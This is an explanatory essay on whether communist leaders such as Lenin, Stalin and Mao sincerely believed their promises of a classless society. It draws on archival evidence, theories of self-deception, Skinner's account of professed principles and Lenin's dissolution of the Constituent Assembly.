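# Whether communist leaders sincerely believed their promises of future equality

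## What communist leaders promised and why their sincerity is disputed

Communist parties governed the Soviet Union until 1991 and have governed mainland China since 1949. In both countries, a handful of leaders held power without legal limits. They said that after a transitional period of party rule, classes would disappear, people would take whatever they needed from the common stock, and nobody would be forced to do anything. Neither country achieved this, and millions of people died under Stalin and Mao in famines, camps and executions. Historians disagree about whether the leaders believed in the society they promised. Until 1991 they relied mostly on speeches and policies as evidence, but since then they have also had some of the leaders' private papers.

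### The promise

The idea goes back to a few pages that Karl Marx wrote in 1875. Lenin turned those pages into a sequence of stages in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in 1917 just before taking power.

The promised path to equality begins with a revolution in which workers overthrow the owners of factories and land. The workers then set up a "dictatorship of the proletariat", the class that lives by wages. This new state uses force against the former owners. Lenin expected it to need much less force than earlier states, because a majority would be holding down a minority.

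The next stage is what Lenin called the first phase of communist society, usually known as socialism. Factories and land belong to everyone. Each worker gets a certificate for the work done and draws goods to match, after deductions for investment, schools, hospitals and the old. Lenin, like Marx, admitted that this is still unequal, because two people who do the same work get the same amount of goods even if one has more children to support. A state of some kind also remains, because someone has to enforce the rule that goods match work.

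In the higher phase of communism, production is so abundant, and people are so used to working without being made to, that nobody needs to measure each person's work. The rule becomes "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". The state "withers away" because there is no class left to hold down and no rationing to police.

Lenin gave no date for the higher phase of communism. He thought it inevitable but wrote that "we do not and cannot know" how quickly it would come. He also objected to the word "promise", saying that socialists had only forecast this phase. Until it arrived, he wanted the "strictest control" over work and consumption. A ruler who tightened control could therefore say he was following the plan, and nobody could cite a missed deadline to show that he had broken his word.

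In *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship*, written three months before he founded the People's Republic of China, Mao (1949) imagined a critic asking whether communists wanted to abolish state power. He replied, "Yes, we do, but not right now", because foreign enemies, domestic enemies and classes still existed. The present task, he said, was to strengthen the army, the police and the courts. He also compared the party to a man who grows old and dies, and said that communists were working to bring about its end.

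Later leaders set bolder timelines. In August 1958 the Chinese party's Central Committee resolved that communism in China was "no longer a remote future event". The resolution, published in English in *People's Communes in China* (Beijing: Foreign Languages Press, 1958), allowed three to six years, or longer in some places, for all rural property to pass to the whole people. Distribution by need would follow "after a number of years", and the state's only function would then be defence against foreign attack.

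Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger write in *Building communism by numbers* that the Soviet party's programmes of 1903 and 1919 described its goal without numerical targets. The programme that replaced them in 1961 promised "communism in the main" by 1980, with targets for food, housing and the length of the working day.

### A short chronology

| Years | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | |
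| 1917 | The Bolsheviks, Lenin's party, take power in Russia. They later rename themselves the Communist Party. Civil war follows, and with it War Communism (1918 to 1921): grain seizure, nationalised industry and a ban on most private trade. |
| 1921 | Lenin brings in the New Economic Policy, a partial return to markets. |
| 1929 | Stalin begins collectivisation, the forced merging of peasant holdings into collective farms. Famine follows in 1932 and 1933. |
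| 1936 to 1938 | The Great Terror: mass arrests and executions. The victims include many Old Bolsheviks, people who had joined the party before 1917. |
| 1953 | Stalin dies. Three years later his successor denounces him. |
| 1985 to 1991 | Gorbachev attempts reform, and the Soviet Union breaks up. |
| **China** | |
| 1949 | The Communist Party wins the civil war and founds the People's Republic. |
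| 1958 to 1962 | The Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very fast industrial and farm growth, ends in famine. |
| 1966 to 1976 | The Cultural Revolution: Mao declares class war, partly against officials of his own party. It ends with his death. |

The Soviet and Chinese famines are linked because Chinese planners modelled their work on the Soviet five-year plans. An Association for Asian Studies account of the Great Leap puts the deaths at six to eight million for Soviet collectivisation and 23 to 55 million for China, where 30 million is the most commonly cited figure.

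These are the leaders who matter most in what follows:

- **Vladimir Lenin** led the Bolsheviks and headed the Soviet government until he died in 1924.
- **Leon Trotsky** built the Red Army, lost the struggle to succeed Lenin, and died in exile in 1940 at the hands of a Soviet agent.
- **Joseph Stalin** became the party's General Secretary in 1922, had beaten his rivals by the end of the decade, and ruled until 1953.
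- **Nikolai Bukharin**, a party theorist, defended the New Economic Policy against Stalin, who had him tried and shot in 1938.
- **Vyacheslav Molotov** and **Lazar Kaganovich** were Stalin's closest lieutenants in the early 1930s and received many of his private letters.
- **Nikita Khrushchev** led the party after Stalin, denounced him in 1956, and fell in 1964.
- **Leonid Brezhnev** replaced Khrushchev and stayed until 1982.
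- **Mikhail Gorbachev** was the last Soviet leader.
- **Mao Zedong** led the Chinese party to power and dominated it until 1976.
- **Peng Dehuai**, Mao's defence minister, criticised the Great Leap in a private letter to him in 1959 and lost his post for it.
- **Liu Shaoqi**, China's head of state, wrote to Mao in 1961 about the ruin he had seen in his home province. He died in custody during the Cultural Revolution.

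### Two simple answers

Many outsiders thought it plain that communist leaders used the ideal of equality to gain and keep power, because conditions in the country fell so far short of the programme. Time's *Communists*, an article on Khrushchev's new programme, noted that decent housing was still a distant goal four decades after Lenin's programme. Khrushchev had ignored Lenin's most radical aims, such as abolishing money and turning the army into a people's militia, and had put off others by another twenty years, which made the ideal look much like an excuse.

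Scholars often took the same view of Stalin. In *Joseph Stalin*, the introduction to a volume of archival studies, Davies and Harris describe the usual portrait of him as a practical politician who wanted power for its own sake and quoted Marx in public to look legitimate. He had, after all, presided over large inequalities and promoted Russian nationalism, which the British historian E. H. Carr thought was the only creed that moved him deeply.

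Leaders who sincerely believed a mistaken theory would also have failed to deliver the equality they promised, so the failure alone doesn't show whether they were sincere.

The opposite view, that the leaders were believers, seems just as plain to people who have read their private papers. Davies and Harris reason that if Stalin had only pretended to be a Marxist, he would have dropped the pretense among friends. Yet he kept using Marxist concepts in his most intimate letters to Molotov, Kaganovich and others. This is strong evidence against the crudest version of cynicism, in which leaders mock the doctrine in private. It is weaker evidence that he believed in the final goal, since a man can think about class enemies every day and hardly ever think about a classless society.

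The unpublished drafts of the party programme are harder to interpret. Fokin and colleagues found that the leadership began drafting a new programme long before 1961. In October 1938 Stalin sent two drafts to the Politburo, the small committee that took the main decisions. One declared that the country was on the threshold of complete communism and listed 32 production targets. A commission under Stalin took over the work in 1939, and another wrote four more drafts from 1947. The party adopted none of them. People who regard communism as a slogan for the masses have little reason to spend years on drafts that the masses never see. But Fokin and colleagues also suggest that the leaders may have held back because they could not easily revise a published timetable without admitting failure. Both cynics and believers who doubted the schedule would have had that reason for caution.

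### What historians can read, and what they cannot

Before 1991, the few foreign scholars who got into Soviet archives had to declare their topic, and officials then decided what they could see. Under Gorbachev, the press filled with revelations about the past. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Blank Spots* (2011) points out that many of them had already come out under Khrushchev, in underground writing or in the West. In *The New Soviet Archival Sources*, Graziosi (1999) recalls the talk of opening archives in those years as "largely empty fanfare".

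The main opening of the archives followed the collapse of communist rule in August 1991. Pantsov (2013), in *Twentieth Century Russia As Viewed From Russian Communist Archives*, judges the former Central Party Archive in Moscow to be the richest of the newly opened collections. Its most useful holding for studying what leaders believed is Stalin's own collection, which includes his correspondence with his inner circle. Scholars have published his letters to Molotov and his exchanges with Kaganovich, and have examined his library, where he marked up Marxist books until the end of his life.

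Other files record how the leaders talked to one another. A historian writing for the History News Network describes transcripts of the party struggle after Lenin's death, in which stenographers noted laughter, noise and applause as well as speech. The Hoover Institution in California has microfilm copies, so researchers can read these without Moscow's permission.

Kuromiya (2007), in *Stalin and His Era*, found that new documents had brought historians closer together on some subjects but set off heated controversy on others, including the Great Terror.

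According to the Wilson Center's *The Final Years of the USSR*, a survey from about 2020, the Presidential Archive, the central archive of the KGB (the Soviet security police) and the foreign intelligence archive never opened. Full transcripts of Politburo meetings under Gorbachev were also unavailable. The survey's outlook was still positive, because Moscow had released millions of pages in 2015 alone.

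That mood has not lasted. *Russian History without Russia* (Bryson, 2025) recounts that in 2016 the Russian government decided to keep KGB records secret until 2044 and put the state archive agency directly under the president. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most Western researchers have struggled to get visas, let alone files. Russians face new limits too. By law anyone may read a Stalin-era case file 75 years after the case closed, but *In the dark* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) reports that an order of 20 March 2025 restricts these files to relatives of the victims. Historians now rely more on archives in the former Soviet republics, such as Ukraine's security archive, which holds many copies of KGB documents.

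China opened its archives less and for a shorter time. Dikötter writes in *Chinese History* that they belong to the party, but for some years historians with a letter of recommendation could read many provincial and county files more than thirty years old. Zhou Xun, who worked in such archives from 2006 to 2010, writes in History Workshop's *Evidence of Mao's Hidden Famine, Inside China's State Archives* that staff refused her files with "death by starvation" in the title. She got more files by asking for "grain procurement", the compulsory delivery of grain to the state, because younger archivists often did not know what it meant. By the end of 2007 many files had vanished from the catalogue, and since 2009 the archives have closed most of the documents she later published.

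The same thing happened elsewhere in China. VOA's *Historians say increased censorship in China makes research hard* cites historians who told Reuters that the vast majority of local archives have restricted access since 2010 and that censors have heavily redacted the digitised files. Scholars abroad have saved part of the record, and Hu's *Foreword* introduces a database of more than 7,000 documents on the Great Leap and the famine. But the Central Archives in Beijing, which keep the top leadership's papers, have never opened to ordinary researchers.

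Messingschlager (2026), in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies*, argues that in China a document's contents affect its chance of being missing, so scholars have to treat the pattern of absences as evidence too. Historians can compare Stalin's private letters with his public speeches. For Mao, they rely much more on the reports officials sent him, his notes on them, and colleagues' recollections. Conclusions about Mao's state of mind should therefore be less confident than those about Stalin's.

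### Two questions

People who argue about the sincerity of these leaders are often arguing about two things at once.

Evidence of whether communist leaders believed their promises includes their letters, the books they read, the way they lived, and any decisions that lost them power for the sake of the doctrine. Leaders may also have believed some claims and not others. For example, a leader could be certain that communism would come while knowing that the year's harvest report was false.

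Whether communist leaders believed their promises is a separate question from whether their sincerity affected what happened. Between 1958 and 1960, Chinese grain output fell by 30 per cent, while the state raised its tax on the communes' grain from 20 to 28 per cent, based on inflated harvest reports. A village lost the same grain whether the men who set that rate trusted the reports or only pretended to. But their beliefs could have affected how long the policy lasted. True figures might have changed the mind of a leader who had believed the false ones, while a leader who was pretending would have learned nothing new from them.

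## What it means for a ruler to be sincere, cynical or self-deceived

Leaders who trusted false harvest reports could have given the same speeches as leaders who only pretended to trust them, but only the first group would have been sincere, meaning that they said what they believed. Cynical leaders profess an ideal they do not hold because doing so helps them gain or keep power.

A ruler can sincerely believe something false, and he can be sincere without having the other virtues people tend to credit him with. He may lack conviction, meaning that he doesn't hold his beliefs firmly. A man who says that communism will probably come can believe it and still give up the idea at the first setback. He may lack good will, because he can long for the equality of people not yet born and feel nothing for the peasants alive today. He may also not be truthful in general. If he expects the revolution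 to free mankind, a lie about a famine may seem to him a minor wrong by comparison.

Historians who find a doctrine absurd may conclude too quickly that no intelligent person believed it. In *Visions of Politics*, the historian Quentin Skinner argues against explaining past beliefs by first asking whether they were true, because people can reason well and still reach false beliefs. By 1917 the Bolsheviks had watched the capitalist powers of Europe fight one another for three years, and Marx's forecast that capitalism would destroy itself could have seemed to them to be coming true.

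### Goal, means and facts

A communist leader could hold any one of three beliefs without the others. He could believe that an equal, classless society was desirable and would come, or that the party's policies would lead to it. He could also believe the party's account of the facts, for example that a harvest was large or that an accused man was a spy.

A ruler can be sincere about a goal but insincere about the means and the facts. Suppose the ruler of a farming country tells a party congress that the nation is on its way to a classless society, that collective farms will take it there, and that this year's harvest is the largest ever. He has believed in the classless society since he was a student. But he doubts that collective farms have much to do with it, and he set them up because peasants were hiding grain he needed for the army. He also knows the harvest failed, because he read the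 report that morning.

His deputy, by contrast, might trust the harvest figures because he has seen no others, and think the farms work well, but not have thought about the classless society in years.

Evidence about a ruler's belief in equality as a goal is easily mistaken for evidence about his other beliefs, such as what he thought of the harvest. A historian could learn a good deal about his commitment to equality from his student diary, but nothing about what he later believed about the harvest. If a harvest report on his desk contradicted what he told the party congress, it would prove that he lied to the congress, but not that he never cared about equality.

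A ruler's beliefs about the goal and about his policies influence each other. If he is certain of the goal, he can regard every bad year as a delay, which gives him less reason to ask whether the farms work.

### Why "sincere or cynical" is a false choice

A leader may be neither plainly sincere nor plainly cynical, even about a single claim. He can want power in order to build communism and also enjoy having it. Both motives usually lead to the same action, so he may never find out which is stronger.

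Belief also varies in strength from week to week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of a husband whose trust in his wife collapses when he meets evidence of an affair. The shock reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful, so he dwells on signs of her love and becomes more confident than the evidence allows. A ruler's faith in his programme could collapse and recover in the same way every time bad reports came in from the provinces.

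In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt described a mixture of gullibility and cynicism at every rank of the Nazi and Soviet movements, with more cynicism nearer the top. On her account, sympathisers outside the party take the leader's public statements literally. Party members know that many of those statements are lies and admire his cunning, yet they believe all the more fervently in the ideology behind them, such as class struggle. Elite bodies such as the secret police learn to treat factual claims as statements of purpose, without asking whether they are true. When told that only Moscow has a subway, they understand this to mean that all other subways should be destroyed.

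According to Arendt, the leader's inner circle regards the ideology as a device for organising the masses and has little or no belief in its goal. But she thought these men shared a "firm and sincere belief in human omnipotence", the idea that enough organisation can achieve anything.

Arendt published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* in 1951, without access to Soviet archives, and took much of her detail from Nazi Germany. Her account of the inner circle fits badly with the Marxist language Stalin used in private letters to his lieutenants. Her more lasting point is that a person can recognize the leader's daily lies and still believe the theory behind them.

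### How people deceive themselves

Self-deception means coming to hold a convenient belief by avoiding or discounting evidence against it. It seems impossible if it works like lying to another person, because the same person would have to both know the truth and be ignorant of it. A plan to fool oneself should also fail, because the person being fooled would know the plan.

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) presents self-deception as a political skill called "doublethink", the ability to hold two contradictory beliefs and accept both. An official who falsifies records must know the truth in order to know what to change, and must then forget that he changed anything. O'Brien, a senior official in the novel, says that the Russian Communists pretended, and perhaps even believed, that they had taken power for a limited time and that a free and equal society was close. He says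 his own party wants power for its own sake. The novel describes doublethink vividly, but it is not evidence that any real official practised it.

Philosophers have found more ordinary solutions to the puzzle, one of which relies on time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official destroys the records of her crime and plants false ones, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the false records and concludes that she is innocent. A dictator could do something similar without planning it. He might punish officials who report bad harvests, then take the next year's favorable reports as proof that his policy works.

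The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that self-deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. A person wants something to be true, so he treats the evidence in a biased way and ends up with a false belief, although his evidence points the other way. Mele later added that the person sees a significant chance that he is wrong and mistakenly thinks he has reasoned properly. Someone who openly admits that he ignores the evidence is wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived.

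In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that seem respectable to them. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and the search feels to them like impartial thinking. A Marxist ruler had plenty of such reasons and could, for example, explain a poor harvest to himself as sabotage by class enemies.

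Self-deception can also produce beliefs that nobody would want to hold. Mele explains these by how bad each possible mistake would be for the believer. A jealous husband who dreads looking a fool needs very little evidence to believe his wife is having an affair. Similarly, a ruler who thinks one undetected traitor could destroy him, and who loses nothing by shooting an innocent man, will need little evidence to believe someone is a spy.

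The biologist Robert Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A conscious liar is under stress, and his eyes, voice or sweating palms may give him away. Someone who has hidden the truth from his own conscious mind shows none of these signs. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that the self-deceiver avoids the mental effort of maintaining a lie and may get a lighter punishment if others discover the deception.

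Two of the habits of self-deception that Trivers lists are common in politics. People construct theories of society that favour themselves, remembering the facts selectively. They also misread their own intentions. In an example from his own life, Trivers wants to go to a distant place but cannot justify the expense, so he jumps at the chance of a trip to somewhere nearer. He thinks of the original destination only when he arrives, and by then it is a short journey away. A ruler could move from emergency powers to permanent ones in the same way, with an honest reason for each step.

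Some experimental evidence supports the theory. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study in which researchers paid people to present a man called Mark as good or bad. The participants took in information about Mark selectively, convincing themselves and then others. Their task was short and the stakes were low, so the experiment is only a rough guide to a lifetime in politics.

The theory also seems to fit a rising politician better than an absolute ruler, because a rising politician has to persuade comrades who could expel him from the party. Once nobody can punish him, he has less to gain from believing his own lies, although he may keep his old beliefs.

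A ruler's organisation may hide the truth from him. Trivers cites the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of NASA before the 1986 Challenger disaster. NASA needed money after the moon landings, so it presented the space shuttle to Congress and the public as cheap. According to Feynman, deceiving the public led the agency to deceive itself, and its leaders no longer wanted to know the facts about safety. A communist government that advertised record harvests had a similar reason to avoid accurate reports from its villages.

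### Whether self-deception explains too much

Critics can object that self-deception fits any evidence. If a ruler defends the doctrine in private, a historian can say he has talked himself into it, and if he mocks it in private, that he is hiding his faith from himself. Historians learn nothing from a diagnosis that no document could refute. Even Trivers admits that the evidence linking disasters to self-deception is "not yet scientific", because researchers study disasters in retrospect.

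The best way to detect self-deception is to look for separate evidence that people know what they deny knowing. In an experiment that Trivers describes, the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played recordings of voices to listeners and measured their skin's electrical response, which jumps when people hear themselves. Some listeners denied that a voice was their own even though their skin reacted to it. People started to deny their own voices after the researchers made them feel bad about themselves, while people who felt better about themselves started to claim other people's voices. We would expect this pattern if people's motives were causing their mistakes.

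Historians can look for self-deception in how a ruler handled information, since they can't take physiological measurements from the dead. We would expect a self-deceived ruler to avoid evidence he could easily get, like the student in a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example who insists she is doing well in biology but won't look at her marks or open her teacher's email. We would also expect him to check facts more carefully when a mistake could hurt him. For example, he might accept the grain figures without question but send inspectors to count the tanks.

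Unlike a self-deceived ruler, a liar wants accurate figures for his own use and keeps them from everyone else. An honestly mistaken ruler has received no good evidence against his belief, or changes his mind when he receives it. If the archives showed that a ruler secretly collected true grain figures and planned by them, that would mean he was lying, and appealing to his unconscious would not justify calling him self-deceived.

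This reply works only where enough documents survive. Even then, as philosophers acknowledge, a person can have the motive and the opportunity to deceive himself and still see the truth, so evidence that a ruler would have found a belief convenient is not enough to show that he held it.

### How a principle can limit a ruler who does not believe it

Lewis Namier, a historian of eighteenth-century British politics, called politicians' professed principles "cant". In *Moral principles and social change*, Skinner (2012) finds two claims in this view. The first is that politicians profess ideals to make their conduct look moral and rational. The second is that these ideals therefore play no part in causing what politicians do, so historians can leave them out of the explanation. Skinner replies that ideals can affect a politician's conduct even when the politician believes none of them.

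His example is Lord Bolingbroke, who opposed Robert Walpole's government in the early eighteenth century. Namier's followers dismissed Bolingbroke's ideas as self-interested "flapdoodle", but according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, they never asked why he chose one kind of flapdoodle over another. Bolingbroke attacked Walpole for corruption and for relying on a standing army because, in the political theory of the day, these were the tools absolute rulers used to crush liberty. Even if he cared only about getting into office, he still had to choose the targets that a friend of liberty would have chosen.

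The same argument can be made about a communist ruler. He needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and foreign sympathisers, and he cannot get all of it by force, so he has to justify his conduct in terms that they accept. He therefore has to avoid conduct that nobody could present as a step towards equality. For example, he could not easily give the steelworks to his sons, even if he wanted to.

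The argument assumes that the audience will hold the ruler to what he says. Bolingbroke faced a Parliament and rivals who could point out any inconsistency. Arendt thought totalitarian movements had removed this check. In her account, sympathisers believe the leader and make him look respectable, while members never expected him to keep his word and so do not desert him when he breaks it. Her example is the Soviet constitution of 1936, which people in Russia and abroad hailed as the end of the revolutionary period. The Great Terror followed, and the regime ignored the constitution without ever repealing it.

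The argument also holds only if the ruler cannot decide what the principle means. Walpole and Bolingbroke did not control the meaning of "liberty", but a communist leader controlled the newspapers, the schools and the official interpretation of Marx. Lenin's plan already allowed for tight control during the transition.

But the leaders acted as if their promises could be held against them. Stalin's draft programmes may have stayed unpublished for fear of missing a public target. When Lenin brought back markets in 1921, he had to present the change to his party as a retreat. Skinner's argument seems strongest for promises that people could check and for policies that openly reversed the doctrine. It is weakest for violence, because the doctrine called for force against class enemies and the leaders decided who those enemies were.

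### What each kind of evidence could show

If Skinner is even partly right, policies that fit the doctrine are weak evidence of belief, since a cynic would have had to adopt many of them too. The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely a believer is than a cynic to produce it.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose a historian begins with even odds that a ruler is a believer or a cynic, and then finds that he talked like a Marxist in private. Suppose also that a believer would talk that way with probability 0.9 and a cynic with probability 0.3. Out of 100 believers and 100 cynics, 90 believers and 30 cynics would leave such a record. The chance that this ruler is a believer is then 90 out of 120:

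0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 per cent

Now suppose that cynics in the party also used Marxist language in private, out of habit or because they feared that a colleague would report them. If a cynic would talk that way with probability 0.7, the sum becomes:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = about 56 per cent

The record is the same in both cases, but in the second the historian's estimate is still close to even odds. More letters may not help much. If a cynic had a 0.3 probability of writing such a letter, a second one would raise the probability that the leader was sincere from 75 to 90 per cent, provided it was independent of the first. But a man who writes one letter out of habit will write the next out of habit too, so a thousand letters could provide little more evidence than one.

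The best evidence that a leader believed in the goal would come from a choice between the ideal and power. A cynic professes the ideal for the sake of power, so he has no reason to give up power for it. Such choices are rare and hard to interpret. A leader who risks his position for a doctrine may have underestimated the risk or expected the gamble to make him stronger.

A condemned man's last words are uncertain evidence of what he believed. He has no career left to protect, but he may hope for a reprieve, fear for his family, want to justify his life, or be loyal to the party more than to its ideas. Arendt noted that condemned men in the Soviet movement often received their sentences calmly, and she explained this by their inability to imagine a life outside the group. A man could feel that way without much belief in a classless society.

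Personal sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity. Years in prison before the revolution, or modest living after it, suggest that a leader cared about something besides comfort, but that could have been equality, power or a place in history.

Private speech is even weaker evidence that a leader believed in the goal, for the reasons given in the worked example. It is most useful to historians when the speaker trusted his listener and had nothing to gain by using the party's language. Public speeches are the weakest evidence, because believers and cynics had equal reason to make them.

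For a ruler's beliefs about the facts, by contrast, the best evidence is private papers, especially working ones such as orders, telegrams and requests for figures. A ruler who wants his subordinates to get something done usually has to tell them what he thinks is happening. A historian would learn little about what a ruler knew of the harvest from his farewell letter about the future of mankind.

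What people say about their past beliefs after a regime has fallen needs particular caution. Arendt recalled that the Allies in occupied Germany could not find one convinced Nazi, although she thought that 90 per cent of the population had probably been sincere sympathisers at some time. She thought their belief had depended on the movement and disappeared with it, so the denials were not simply cowardice or opportunism. Similarly, a former communist official who said after 1991 that he had never believed in communism might have been honestly describing how he felt by then, even if he had once believed in it.

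## Lenin's motives and his commitment to democracy

In January 1918, about ten weeks after taking office, Lenin closed an elected assembly that his government had promised to respect, choosing power over that democratic promise. Historians agree about this and about most of what he did afterwards, but they disagree about whether he ever meant what he promised.

### Rival portraits

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who also served on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought Lenin wanted power for its own sake and used Marxism to disguise this. Dmitri Volkogonov, a Soviet general who became a historian, also came to believe that Lenin was bent on power and despised the people he claimed to free. Few people had read more of the Soviet files than Volkogonov. According to Times Higher Education's *The ruthless revolutionary*, he chaired the commission that declassified some 78 million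 of them after August 1991, and he cited 350 unpublished Lenin letters in his own work.

Lars Lih, an independent scholar, sees Lenin as a sincere follower of European social democracy. He and Pipes disagree most sharply about *What Is to Be Done?*, the 1902 pamphlet that made Lenin well known. In it, Lenin argued that workers left to themselves would only form trade unions, and that a party of full-time revolutionaries had to bring them socialism from outside. Pipes took this as a plan for a conspiracy in the Russian tradition. Lih thinks Lenin was trying to build something like the German Social Democratic Party, a mass party that worked in the open, but in a country where the police arrested socialists. He thinks Lenin was, if anything, too confident that the workers would follow.

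Lih also collected what Lenin wrote after 1914 about Karl Kautsky, the German party's leading theorist. *A Lars Lih Bibliography* (2014) lists the collection as "Kautsky when he was a Marxist". Lenin was by then calling Kautsky a renegade because he believed that Kautsky had deserted a doctrine that he himself still held.

Pipes and Lih both have political admirers and enemies. A reviewer in the London Review of Books describes Pipes as famous for his hatred of communism, while *The Real Vladimir Lenin* (2016), in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, praises Lih for taking on the "Cold War warriors". Lih's *What Was Bolshevism?* came out in paperback in 2024. Biggart explains in a review article of the same title that the book collects sixteen articles from 1986 to 2016, adds three new chapters, and relies on close reading of what communist leaders wrote. That method suits the years when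 Lenin did little but write better than the years when he gave orders.

Robert Service, a British historian who wrote four volumes on Lenin, takes a position between them. A 2001 review in The New York Review of Books describes Service's Lenin as a man who never wavered in his hatred of Russia's autocracy and backwardness or in his certainty that Marx had shown the way to socialism. In this account, Lenin treated everything else as tactics and wanted power for a purpose, not for its own sake.

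Lenin's life before 1917 fits Service's account of his motives better than Pipes's. During the First World War he spent days in a Swiss library reading Hegel's *Logic*, with no audience to impress. He had quarrelled with most of his ablest allies, and in 1914 his party's newspaper printed only 40,000 copies. Anyone who wanted only power had easier ways to seek it, although many educated Russians expected a revolution soon.

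Alexander Rabinowitch, an American historian, focused more on the Bolshevik party than on Lenin. In *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), he described the Petrograd Bolsheviks of 1917 as a loosely run mass party whose leaders argued openly and often ignored Lenin. In September the Central Committee rejected his demands for an immediate rising. In October it followed Trotsky's plan to take power in the name of the soviets, the councils that workers and soldiers had elected, rather than the party. This meant Bolsheviks could support the October rising without wanting one party to rule alone, as many did.

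### What *The State and Revolution* promised

Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* in August and September 1917, while hiding in Finland to avoid arrest. Its model of government was the Paris Commune, the council that ran Paris for two months in 1871. Citizens would elect every official and could dismiss any of them at any time. No official would earn more than an ordinary worker. The armed people would replace the army and the police. Elected bodies would remain, but the deputies would carry out their own laws instead of leaving that to ministries.

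Lenin thought ordinary people could run the administration because capitalism had already reduced most of it to registering, filing and checking, which any literate person could do. He took the post office as his example. He called the idea of abolishing officials overnight a utopia. He wanted "strict, iron discipline" in production and wanted everyone to obey the "armed vanguard" of the working people.

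The former owners would lose their political rights, and Lenin thought the majority could suppress them "almost without a 'machine'". He said very little about rival parties and did not say what should happen if most people voted against the party that spoke for the workers.

There is fairly good evidence that Lenin believed what he said in *The State and Revolution* when he wrote it. In July 1917 he asked his colleague Lev Kamenev to publish his notes for the book if he was killed. The book came out only in 1918, too late to help him take power. The Bolsheviks never put the system it proposed into practice. Lenin kept his own salary modest, but appointed officials soon ran the country under party orders, and in 1918 Trotsky built a conscript army in which soldiers no longer chose their officers.

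### The Constituent Assembly

After the tsar fell in February 1917, liberals and socialists, including the Bolsheviks, wanted an elected Constituent Assembly to decide how Russia should be governed. The Bolsheviks accused the Provisional Government of delaying the election, and they let it go ahead after they overthrew that government in October.

Lenin's statements over the next weeks show his position changing. Dates here follow the old Russian calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one. In his *Report on Land* on 26 October, he told the congress of soviets that a democratic government could not ignore the masses even when it disagreed with them. If the peasants gave the Socialist-Revolutionaries a majority in the Assembly, he said, "what of it?" His land decree, largely taken from that party, was to be provisional until the Assembly met.

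Voting for the Assembly began on 12 November. Two days later, at *The Extraordinary All-Russia Congress Of Soviets Of Peasants' Deputies*, Lenin said that the Assembly's work would depend on the country's mood, and advised his listeners to trust that mood but not forget their rifles.

The Bolsheviks lost the 1917 election to the Constituent Assembly. Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly* gives the Socialist-Revolutionaries, the main peasant party, about half of the 42 million votes. The Bolsheviks won 24 per cent and the liberal Kadets 5 per cent. In *The Constituent Assembly Elections and the Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1919), Lenin analysed the returns from 54 of the 79 constituencies. He took the figures from an opponent's article and did not dispute them.

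| Where | Bolsheviks | Socialist-Revolutionaries |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 constituencies | 25% | 58%, with their sister parties among other nationalities |
| Petrograd city | 45% | 16% |
| Moscow city | 50% | 8% |
| Volga and Black Earth region | 16% | 70% |
| Siberia | 10% | 75% |

On 1 December, as the results came in, Lenin defended a decree that outlawed the Kadet leaders as enemies of the people. According to *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee*, he granted that in peaceful conditions nobody knew a better institution than the Assembly for finding out what the people wanted, but said that the people's interests stood above those of any democratic institution.

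Within two weeks, Lenin (1917) set out his full case in his *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*. He argued that the voters had chosen from outdated lists, because the Socialist-Revolutionaries had put up joint candidates in October and then split, and their left wing now supported the Bolsheviks. He also argued that most people had voted before they understood the October revolution, and that the soviets were in any case a higher form of democracy. The Assembly could avoid a crisis, he wrote, if it accepted new elections and recognised Soviet power without reservation. Otherwise the government would settle the matter "in a revolutionary way".

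The Constituent Assembly met once, on 5 January 1918. The delegates elected a Socialist-Revolutionary as their president and passed a land law before the guards told them to go home. The next day Red Guards kept them out. In his draft decree dissolving the Assembly (translated on the Marxists Internet Archive), Lenin wrote that it could now only be a "screen" for people trying to overthrow the soviets.

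Lenin's complaint about the lists was fair, because the peasants had been unable to choose between the two wings of the Socialist Revolutionary party. A new election would have fixed this, but Lenin offered one only if the Assembly first accepted the result he wanted, and the Bolsheviks never held one after he closed it.

By 1919 Lenin no longer needed the complaint about outdated lists. He wrote that it mocked Marx to say the workers must win a majority before taking power. He argued that they should take power first and then use the state to win the majority over. He probably already thought so in 1917, which would make the complaint a pretext. In his speech on the dissolution of the Constituent Assembly, he reminded his audience that he had ranked the soviets above any parliament since April 1917. He therefore did not invent a new theory of democracy after losing a vote, but his assurance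 to the peasants in October looks tactical.

Other Bolsheviks took the Assembly more seriously. Lenin complained in the *Theses* that a few of the party's leaders were judging it by ordinary legal standards. This fits Rabinowitch's account of the party, and it means that Lenin's colleagues had presented the democratic alternative to him before he rejected it.

### The secret police and the ban on factions

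In December 1917 the government also created the Cheka, its first secret police. According to a Library of Congress exhibition text that Woord reposts, the Bolsheviks meant to abolish it once they had consolidated power. It was the kind of special force that *The State and Revolution* had called unnecessary, and it lasted under a series of new names until 1991.

The party itself stayed fairly free for longer. Its members argued openly over the peace with Germany in 1918 and over the trade unions in 1920. In March 1921 Lenin had the Tenth Party Congress ban factions, meaning groups within the party with their own programme and discipline. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee to expel even its own members by a two-thirds vote.

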